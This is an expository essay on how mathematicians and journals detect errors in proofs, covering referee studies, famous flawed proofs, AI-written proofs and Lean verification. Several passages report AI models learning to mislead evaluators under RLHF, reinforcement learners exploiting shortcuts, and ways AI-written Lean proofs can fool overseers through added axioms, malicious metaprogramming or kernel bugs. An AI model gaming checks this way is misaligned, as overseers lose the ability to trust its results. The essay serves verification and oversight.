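Weber's participants often relied on examples. On 77 occasions, a participant hesitated over a step and then became convinced that it was right. In 15 of these cases the participant proved the step, in 33 they justified it informally, and in 19 they only looked at examples. The other ten didn't fit a category. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even *a* after trying only *a* = 2, which gives 10. The claim is true, because 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 and so does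 every power of 9. But many false claims would also pass a test on one example.

The mathematicians had more trouble with a correct proof about odd perfect numbers, taken from an expository journal. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does.) Four participants accepted the proof, and the other four couldn't tell whether one of its steps was justified. Here unfamiliarity led to doubt rather than a wrong verdict, but a reviewer who has to give a verdict could resolve the doubt either way. One participant told Weber that if he got stuck on a printed proof in a field he didn't know, he would probably believe it. Another, an analyst, said he had to check every step in number theory because he didn't trust his intuition there, whereas in analysis he had plenty of counterexamples and a good sense of which arguments would work.

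Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University. All the mathematicians and 55% of the undergraduates rejected Weber's flawed proof about primes. The two groups spent about the same time reading, but the mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the flawed proof they did this especially where a line needed a reason that the proof didn't state. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the formulae.

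Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were trying harder to work out the unstated reasons. A generalist can do this with any proof, but it works best when the reader can supply the reason. In ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed solution to First Proof's problem 5, the reason was a cited theorem that held only almost everywhere, and looking back at the previous line would not have revealed that.

### Disagreement about what counts as a proof

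Mathematicians can also disagree about a short proof when they all see the same thing. Five of the 12 mathematicians in Loughborough rejected the argument that Selden and Selden regarded as a proof, and they split six to six on an argument from calculus.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, tested this on a larger scale by asking 109 research-active mathematicians about one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, report that the argument derives the integral of 1/*x* by making substitutions and taking limits, and that 29 of the mathematicians judged it valid and 80 invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

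It is easy to see how an argument of this general type could divide competent readers. For any power *k* other than −1, the area under the curve *t*ᵏ between 1 and *x* is

(*x*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (*k* + 1).

As *k* approaches −1, this expression approaches ln *x*, which is the correct area under 1/*t*. But the argument assumes that the limit of the areas is the area under the limiting curve, which is true here but not for every family of curves. Readers may disagree about whether this step is routine or a gap.

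The 27% who accepted the proof may not have missed anything. When Inglis and colleagues showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised, they usually kept their verdict. If they had simply overlooked the problem, many of them would probably have changed their minds. Hanna and Larvor suggest that some may have meant that they could make the argument valid themselves. They also warn that nobody knows how carefully the participants read the proof, and that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe.

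There is less disagreement about more typical proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe an online study in which Weber and Czocher (2019) asked nearly 100 mathematicians about five arguments. More than 98% accepted each of the two textbook proofs, and everyone rejected an argument based only on examples. They were divided over a computer-assisted proof, which 62% accepted, and a purely visual one, which 39% accepted.

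### Errors planted in medical papers

The larger experiments come from medical journals, where researchers have sent reviewers papers with planted errors. In a 1998 study, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an experiment by Baxt and colleagues in which 68% of reviewers did not realize that a fictitious manuscript's results didn't support its conclusions.

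Schroter and colleagues ran the biggest of these experiments with 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught training package or no training. Each reviewer was to read three papers, one before the training and two after. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

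The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Individual reviewers varied widely (the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9). Some errors were also easier to find than others. According to the study's abstract, as quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, reviewers caught biased randomization most often, more than 60% of the time. If 60% of reviewers caught that error in the first paper, they caught the other eight only about 25% of the time on average.

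Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, the two trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later, there was no longer evidence of a benefit.

The 30% figure does not measure how often generalists find errors in proofs. The planted errors were mistakes of method, and reviewers who knew how clinical trials work could in principle have seen all of them, so the misses probably had more to do with attention, time and effort than with missing specialist knowledge. A generalist reading a research-level proof has those problems too, and may also lack the knowledge needed to see some of the errors. On the other hand, a reviewer who has already found three serious errors may stop listing them, so the figure could understate what a determined reader would find.

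The number of errors in a paper also affects whether a reviewer finds any. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each error, independently of the others. In a proof with a single fatal error, the chance of finding it is 30%. In a paper with nine errors, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. This may partly explain why 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper even though they had missed most of its errors.

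### Skilled outsiders with access to the web

The clearest comparison between specialists and capable outsiders comes from exam questions. For *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) asked experts in biology, physics and chemistry to write hard multiple-choice questions with four options. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average, but they answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

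The question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong, so the gap is wider than it would be for randomly chosen technical questions. AI models have since overtaken the experts, and *GPQA* is no longer hard for them. But the gap between experts and outsiders still shows that intelligence, time and a search engine may not be enough to replace training in a field.

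This task differs from reviewing a proof, however, because the outsiders had to find an answer themselves, with no argument to follow. A written proof gives the reader much more to work with, which helps if the proof makes its difficulties clear but can lead the reader to the wrong verdict if the proof is wrong and persuasive.

### When good writing stops being a signal

Someone who can't check every step of a proof may judge it partly by how it is written and who wrote it. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they would be more inclined to think a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it.

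These habits make sense for human authors, because their bad mathematics tends to come with bad writing. That is part of what Klowden and Tao call a "smell", but language models write fluently whether or not their mathematics is correct.

A reviewer can learn a lot from how well a proof is written, without checking any mathematics, and loses that information when sloppy writing no longer signals errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all submitted proofs are flawed, and that 60% of the flawed proofs but only 10% of the sound ones are sloppily written. Out of 200 proofs, 130 are then well written, 40 of them flawed, and 70 are sloppy, 60 of them flawed. A well-written proof is therefore flawed with probability 40/130, or about 31%, and a sloppy one with probability 60/70, or about 86%.

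Now suppose that an AI system writes all 200 proofs, and 95% of both the correct and the flawed ones are well written. Then a well-written proof is flawed with probability 95/190, or 50%. The quality of the writing no longer helps a reviewer tell which proofs are flawed, but a reviewer who learned to judge proofs from human papers may still act as if the risk were 31%.

Knowing that an AI system wrote a proof doesn't tell the reviewer much about how far to trust it. A mathematician will work hard to make sense of an odd step in a colleague's proof, but will often assume that an odd step in a student's proof is nonsense. Neither habit suits AI-written proofs, because in First Proof's June test AI systems produced both essentially flawless proofs and invented citations.

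Training can also make the writing misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer. After the models were trained on human approval, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% in question answering and 18% in programming. The programming model learned to write incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read. These percentages don't carry over to proofs or to 2026 systems, but the study shows that a model can learn to avoid the particular mistakes its reviewers look for.

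### Why adding generalists may not help

When one reviewer misses most errors, the obvious remedy is to use several. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, three reviewers would all miss it with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so together they would find about 66% of flaws. Ten reviewers would find about 97%.

This calculation assumes that all flaws are equally visible. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each flaw in one half of the flaws, and no chance of finding those in the other half, because seeing them requires knowledge that none of the reviewers has. Each reviewer still finds 30% of flaws on average, but three reviewers together find only about 47% (half of 1 − 0.4³), and no number of such reviewers can find more than 50%.

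| Number of reviewers | Flaws found if all are equally visible | Flaws found if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | just under 50% |

The split into two equal halves is only an illustration, but the effect is general. If each reviewer independently finds a flaw with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* reviewers finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a given average *p*, any variation in *p* between flaws lowers the share of flaws that a group of two or more reviewers finds. Detection rates did vary in the medical papers, where reviewers caught biased randomization more often than any other error.

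Comparing generalist reviewers' reports won't reveal the flaws that none of them can see. Suppose a large set of proofs contains 100 flaws, and half of them are invisible to generalists. Two generalists each find 30 of the 50 visible flaws, and on average 18 of these are the same. A standard way to estimate how many errors remain uses this overlap. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%, so the method assumes that the second reviewer found 60% of all flaws. If 30 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 50, which leaves out the 50 invisible flaws. The reviewers could reasonably conclude that they had found 42 of 50 flaws between them, when there were actually 100.

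Adding a specialist helps more than adding another generalist, because a specialist can see flaws that generalists can't. If three generalists together find 47% of the flaws, a fourth would raise the share to 49%. A specialist who finds 60% of the flaws generalists can see, and 60% of those they can't, would raise it to 79%.

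## How does refereeing in mathematics find errors, and what does it let through?

Refereeing finds many problems in mathematical papers, but a typical referee works alone and doesn't check every line. Greiffenhagen (2023) describes the process in detail in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*. He interviewed 87 journal editors, mostly from higher-ranking journals, and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 referee reports.

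### From submission to decision

At leading journals, the editor first asks one or more senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether the result would be important if it were correct. In *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023), Greiffenhagen dates this practice to the early 2000s, when submissions were growing much faster than the number of experts available to read them. One editor expected the expert to spend one to five minutes on the paper. Another said that most rejected papers are turned down because they aren't interesting enough, so a rejection often doesn't indicate that the proof is wrong.

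If the quick opinion is favourable, the editor looks for somebody to check the proof. This is often a younger mathematician, whom the senior one may have recommended. There may be few candidates. One editor thought that for some papers only about five people in the world can follow all the details. Editors regard correctness as objective, so they may accept a referee who is close to the author, or even one the author suggested. They usually ask for only one report, because a second would duplicate a lot of work. A paper that combines several subfields may get a referee from each.

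Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent eight to ten hours refereeing an average paper, though 50 hours wasn't unusual for one of them, and another recalled doing almost nothing else for six weeks. The referee then sends the editor a recommendation, usually with a list of misprints and of steps that need more explanation. The author revises the paper, sometimes several times, and the editor decides whether to accept it. A paper that has passed the quick opinion has an 80–90% chance of acceptance at some journals and less than a 50% chance at others.

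### What referees check

For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors and received 13 replies. Of the 11 who answered a question about checking proofs, six thought a referee should check all of them in detail and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that he would be happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that only 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness, with estimates of 61% at top journals and 43% at middle-ranking ones. These are the opinions of a few people, but the editors had seen many reports and had no obvious reason to make their own journals look worse.

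Referees who skip lines may be doing so deliberately. Several of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they begin with the outline of the argument and look for steps they wouldn't know how to do themselves. One said that with a famous problem he might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because he had worked on the problem and knew where the difficulty had to be. Referees also slow down when a lemma doesn't fit what they know about the area, when the methods seem too weak for the theorem, or when the level of detail suddenly drops. They often skip the parts they could do themselves. One referee admitted that after reading an excellent first part, he had taken the second part on trust.

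The author's record also affects how closely referees read. Most mathematics journals tell the referee who wrote the paper, and editors defend this as a way to save time. A mathematician whose earlier papers have held up gets more benefit of the doubt than a recent PhD student. But referees look harder when a known author moves into a new area, or has a reputation for sloppy papers, as some do. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) found a similar effect in interviews with nine mathematicians when the supposed author of an argument was varied.

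This system may still be more consistent than refereeing elsewhere. Geist and colleagues compared how often referees agreed in different fields, using conferences for the mathematical side because journals seldom have two reports to compare. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If referees agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Using a version of kappa that counts a near miss as half an agreement, Geist and colleagues found a value of 0.78 for a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. But the referees' verdicts reflect a paper's importance as well as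 its correctness.

Before building on a proof, many mathematicians want to know that several experts have checked it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) argues that this is reasonable because experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each additional check makes it less likely that a substantial error remains. The benefit is smaller if the experts tend to miss the same errors.

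### Gaps, questions and stalemates

Referees find steps they can't follow more often than plainly false statements that destroy a result, which are rare. Greiffenhagen quotes a mathematician who describes a typical gap as a place where a "miracle" gets the reader from line three to line four. The referee may not know whether the step is wrong or merely unfamiliar, so he or she asks the author to explain it, and often the author can. One referee wrote in a second report that he no longer knew why he had objected to a proof in the first.

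The best-known gap of this kind was in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993. Two referees spent the summer checking it and emailed him daily. He easily answered most of the questions from one of them, Nick Katz, but one question he couldn't answer exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had already attended a lecture course on the proof without noticing the problem. Wiles repaired the proof in 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

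Katz was a specialist who had heard the argument before, and he still needed months of close reading to find the flaw. He also needed Wiles to try to answer his questions, because a question about an unclear step is only useful if somebody who understands the proof tries to answer it and can recognize that the answer doesn't work.

Sometimes the questions don't settle whether a result is correct. An editor told Greiffenhagen that he had asked for quick opinions on a paper and heard nothing back. He learned at a party that this was because people in the field doubted the result but hadn't found a mistake.

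The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is a much larger case of this. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, called r, is usually larger than c. But for 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so r is only 6 while c is 9. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, however close to 1, only finitely many such sums have c larger than r raised to that exponent.

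Mochizuki posted his proof in 2012, in four papers that ran to more than 500 pages and used a theory he had developed largely alone. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading specialists in neighbouring areas, spent several days with him in Kyoto. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper, had a gap that small changes couldn't repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating different copies of the same object as identical. In 2021, a journal published the papers. Mochizuki was its editor-in-chief, but other editors had handled them. In 2024, Kirti Joshi said he had found a way to complete the argument, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected his proposal.

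Here the critics could point to a specific line, and the author was available and willing to answer. But the two sides disagreed about whether the critics had understood the theory, and few other people knew it well enough to judge. An editor has nobody independent to ask when the only specialists in a theory are its inventor and his close colleagues.

### A proof too large to referee

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture posed a different problem for its referees, who couldn't finish checking it. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales completed the proof in 1998 with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It combined hundreds of pages of text with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a team of 12 referees. After several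 years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all of it, and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005.

The referees were experts in the right field and had found no fatal error, but they could not check so many cases and calculations. Hales responded by starting a project to write a formal proof that a computer could check, and he and his collaborators finished it in 2014. In the process they found and repaired a gap in the original text, though the theorem and the overall strategy survived. The referees' 99% certainty was therefore about right, but 12 people had spent years reaching it.

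### When everyone trusts the author

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found a mistake in one of his own papers while lecturing on it around 1999. The paper was from 1993, and other mathematicians had studied it in seminars and used it in their work. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma couldn't be saved as he had stated it. He replaced it with a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for the later results.

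Another of Voevodsky's errors lasted longer. Around 1990, he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about the algebraic description of shapes. In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem couldn't be true, but didn't identify the false step in their proof. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded themselves that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013.

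He later wrote that mathematicians hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen's referees save time in much the same way. These shortcuts usually work well, but both fail when a respected author makes a mistake in a step that looks routine. An editor told Greiffenhagen that the hardest papers to handle were technical ones by very good mathematicians, with subtly wrong proofs of statements that everyone thinks are true.

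### How many published proofs are wrong?

Nobody has a reliable error rate for published mathematics. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 list of about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but a rate can't be calculated from a list of errors without knowing how many papers were checked. He also cites a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* who said, partly in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers were flawed. His own interviewees thought that serious mistakes were rare, and he sees one sign of this in the fact that they remembered individual cases as stories worth telling.

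Those impressions come from the errors that people noticed. Mathematicians usually discover a mistake when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and several editors thought that authors find more errors in their own papers than anyone else does. One interviewee withdrew a paper that the referee had passed after finding a serious mistake while correcting the final printer's proofs. The result was true, and somebody else proved it two years later. An error in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. Another interviewee's student built on one such paper and had a false result on the blackboard before his supervisor saw that something was wrong.

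AI systems have made it much easier to check papers that nobody was going to reread. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that Aletheia, the agent Google DeepMind later entered in First Proof, caught an error that cryptography experts had missed. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five mistakes were real.

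One mistake was in his own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain transformations incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold once this was corrected. His co-author had told him about the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other mistakes were worse, because the theorems as stated had counterexamples.

If "a few dozen" means about 40, at least one paper in eight contained a mistake. But Castillo-Ramirez chose the papers himself, and he doesn't know how many errors the AI missed in the others. All five of the system's flags were correct, but if only 55% of its flags were correct in general, there would still be a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of five correct ones in a row. His more useful finding may be that checking a specific counterexample takes minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

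Google DeepMind has done something similar with thousands of mathematics and computer science papers, which its model Gemini 4 translated into Lean. It released the collection, Formal Papers, in early December 2026, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) gives the total as 27,939. When the model couldn't prove a translated statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check that instead, according to *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. The entries for 1,109 papers (4.0%) have a section called "Refuted Key Results". The newsletter writer Noles, in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, puts the share at 2.1% for mathematics and 5.9% for computer science.

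One of these papers, on Bayesian learning, assumed that a certain loss function reaches its minimum. The counterexample is a curve that, like e⁻ˣ, keeps falling towards zero as x grows but never reaches it. The assumption affected several theorems, but the model added the missing condition and proved a corrected version.

At least two of the disputed papers had been refereed, as miho reports in *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*. One, published in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* in 2025, includes a claim that certain averages approach 1, but the model produced a case where their real part stays at one half. The model proposed a repair but found other problems it couldn't repair. The second paper, from the 2026 proceedings of the computer science conference ICALP, adds a rule to a proof system and claims that this gives the system more computational power.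 The objection is that the new rule already follows from the old ones, so adding it changes nothing. This affects three of the paper's claims, and the model offered no repair.

Specialists have not yet confirmed these objections. If they do, the errors will be good examples of what refereeing lets through. As 新智元 notes, the collection's records state that AI agents reviewed the entries and that nobody has contacted the papers' authors. A valid counterexample to the Lean statement refutes the paper only if that statement correctly translates the paper's claim. The *Formal Papers* page from Google DeepMind warns that this match still requires human verification. A discrepancy can also come from a condition that everyone in the field takes for granted.

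The true error rate for published mathematics could therefore be higher or lower than 4%. Some of the flags will be false, and many of the papers are preprints that no referee has seen. But the model can also miss an error by translating what the author should have written. It takes some well-known results as axioms, so it would not catch a mistake in one of those. According to miho, about three quarters of the papers carry lesser remarks, such as differences in wording. An editor who received all of these would need a specialist to work out which ones matter.

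### When an AI system wrote the proof

The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed agreed that the author has the main responsibility for correctness. One put the author's responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%. A mathematician who publishes a false theorem loses standing with future referees, and so has a strong reason to check the proof before submitting it. An AI system has no career to protect. The company behind it may care about its reputation, but a company that releases hundreds of manuscripts at once can survive a few withdrawals more easily than a young mathematician can survive one.

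AI authorship also makes it harder for a referee to decide where to look. A human author's good record in an area is evidence that the routine parts of a proof are sound. A model's record is harder to use, because a new version may replace the model within months and success on one problem is weaker evidence of success on the next. In First Proof's June test, one system's answers ranged from essentially flawless to rejected. The parts that a referee would normally skip as standard therefore deserve more attention, although referees have less time to check them.

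Questioning the author also works differently when a model wrote the proof. A model will answer at any hour, which may help a referee who is stuck on a step that is merely unfamiliar. But Wiles's inability to answer Katz was itself evidence of a flaw. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Scientific American in early 2026 that a model produces a solution 90% of the time and sounds confident about it. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* also describes people with no expertise in the problems who had collected proofs from AI systems and didn't know what to do with them. If such a person submits a proof to a journal and the referee asks about a gap, the person can only pass the question to the model and send back its answer.

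Editors were already complaining to Greiffenhagen of "too many papers, not enough referees", and a few thought the system was collapsing. Even with only the ordinary level of scrutiny, at eight to ten hours each, refereeing the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours. That is three or four years of full-time work for one person, if one person could understand all of them.

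Errors that get past the referee may also survive longer in AI-written proofs. Human authors often find their own mistakes when they return to a proof while writing their next paper. If nobody returns to an AI-written proof in this way, its theorem may go unused and its errors may go unnoticed.

### Rules for AI-written papers

The main rule is older than the current wave of AI-written proofs. In early 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, said that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. The preprint server arXiv, where most mathematicians first post their papers, adopted a similar rule at about the same time. Its rule made human authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and required them to report significant use of AI tools.

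Later changes at arXiv mostly addressed the number of submissions, and the two main ones don't require anyone to check a proof. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, after AI made them easy to write and submissions surged. In January 2026, arXiv stopped treating a university email address as enough for new authors, who now also need earlier papers on the server or the support of an established author.

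Mathematicians soon asked for more specific rules. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reported in June that OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture was correct but challenged the field's norms for checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open. As of February, according to Scientific American, no major mathematics journal had published a refereed proof that cited the use of a language model, so editors had little experience with such proofs.

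The argument for making a human responsible for a proof is that authors do most of the checking, and this rule keeps them doing it. Editors told Greiffenhagen that they disliked young mathematicians using referees to find out whether their own results were right. One asked, "if you're not willing to vouch for it, who else can?" The same objection applies to a person who submits a proof that only a model has read. The rule also gives the referee somebody to question. The rule worked well for the Erdős result, which nine mathematicians could explain.

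But anybody can accept responsibility for a proof without understanding it. A person with no mathematical reputation risks little by being wrong, and the rule doesn't test whether an author could answer a referee's questions. A referee who reads a disclosure knows that a model was involved, but not whether it corrected the grammar, wrote the whole proof, or did something in between. Authors who expect a hostile reading also have a reason to leave the disclosure out. Asking newcomers for an established supporter reduces the number of bad submissions, but it also hinders an outsider with a correct proof and no contacts in the field.

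Some journals won't accept a paper that relies on unpublished results, according to Greiffenhagen's interviewees. If a correct AI-written proof goes unpublished because nobody is willing to vouch for it, mathematicians who want to use its theorem may have to prove it again or publish in a different journal.

Castillo-Ramirez would rather add a check than a barrier. He cites the mathematician David Craven's proposal that authors should run their papers through a language model before submitting them, and suggests that journals could offer this check themselves, with referees examining any concrete objections. This would suit a referee who has ten hours for a paper, because a specific objection is quick to test. But an editor with too many papers and too few referees might start to treat a report with no objections as a substitute for a specialist. Castillo-Ramirez warns that a paper isn't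 correct just because the AI found nothing wrong with it.

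## What does a computer-checked proof rule out?

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof by the same fixed rules, whereas a referee chooses which steps to check and how closely. The idea is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces it to David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement must be an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Nesterov doesn't know of any mathematician who has tried to publish an article in this form. Lean makes proofs close to this form practical because software fills in most of the tiny steps.

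### How Lean checks a proof

In most programming languages, a type describes a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. In Lean, a statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and the terms of that type are its proofs. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Lean's kernel checks a proof by computing the term's type and comparing it with the statement.

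Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

In the first line, p and q are statements, h is a proof of "p and q", and the goal is "q and p". The second line pairs the two halves of h in the opposite order. If the author forgets to swap them and writes `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, Lean reports an error, because the first half must be a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p.

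Writing every term by hand would take far too long, so authors use tactics, which are small programs that search for a term. One of them, `linarith`, looks for proofs in linear arithmetic:

```
theorem subtract (a b c d : ℤ) (h₁ : a > b) (h₂ : c > d) :
    a - c > b - d := by
  linarith
```

This is the inference that fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1. `linarith` finds no proof, and Lean reports an error. If the author changes `c > d` to `c < d`, the theorem becomes true and `linarith` proves it. The kernel then checks the proof term that `linarith` produced, so a mistake in the tactic can't get a false theorem accepted.

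Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example from a published paper. The author had assumed n > 2, but one step needed 0 < n − 3, which fails when n is 3. A human reader could easily take n > 2 to be enough, but Lean's `linarith` couldn't complete the step, and the author added a footnote to the paper.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

In Lean, a theorem with hypotheses is a function that takes proofs of those hypotheses as inputs. For example, Mathlib's version of the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function attains a largest value on a set, requires a proof that the set is compact. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact only if it includes both endpoints, so applying the theorem to 1/x on the interval without endpoints would require a proof of a false statement.

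Lean would also catch the subtle error in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to First Proof's problem 5. "For almost every x" and "for every x" are different types, so Lean wouldn't accept a proof of the first where the argument needs the second.

This protection works only if the formal version of the cited theorem has the right hypotheses. But a Lean proof can't simply cite a paper. Somebody has to prove the theorem in Lean first, and if an AI system drops a hypothesis and the theorem becomes false, it won't find a proof. The June submissions to First Proof that relied on bad citations could not have been completed in Lean until the system proved the missing result or found an argument that didn't need it.

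The author's reputation and the quality of the prose don't affect the check. The kernel is also useful for training because, unlike a human judge, it works equally well in every field. But a system trained this way would also be rewarded for any trick that gets a false proof accepted. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura expects reinforcement learning agents to exploit every shortcut they can find.

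### What an overseer still has to trust

The kernel checks a proof relative to the axioms it uses. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` says that when one sorts objects into classes, related objects give the same class.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one.

But an author can declare more axioms. For example, an author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the theorem's proof depends on.

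`#print axioms` also finds missing proofs. Authors can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that `sorry` is itself a term, which is why the command can detect it.

Metaprogramming is harder to guard against. Lean lets users write programs that change how it reads their files, which is how mathematicians add notation and tactics. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* points out that these programs can run arbitrary code while Lean processes a file. The text a reader sees may therefore differ from what the kernel receives.

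Bugs in Lean can also make the build go wrong. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a nonsensical proof next to the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays for a proved theorem. The security company had found a bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was in a function outside the kernel that cuts up text strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

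The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The overseer writes a file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the author's file proves exactly that statement from those axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel again.

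In February 2026, shortly before the First Proof organizers published their solutions, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. He gave two main reasons:

1. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three, or rely on malicious metaprogramming.
2. The formal statement may contain a subtle error that lets the system prove it on a technicality. This is a particular risk if an AI system also wrote the statement.

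Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London runs a blog about Lean called the Xena Project. In November, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out a longer test for Lean code, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* later applied to 26 files of its own. It has four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
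4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can help with the last three. The first needs a person, because the kernel has only the formal statement and nothing to compare it with. About 45% of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code, but according to the Xena Project, in many cases nobody had yet run these tests on it systematically. Buzzard had no reason to think the code would fail.

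### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, which has no valid proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone with such a proof could have "proved" that 2 + 2 = 5.

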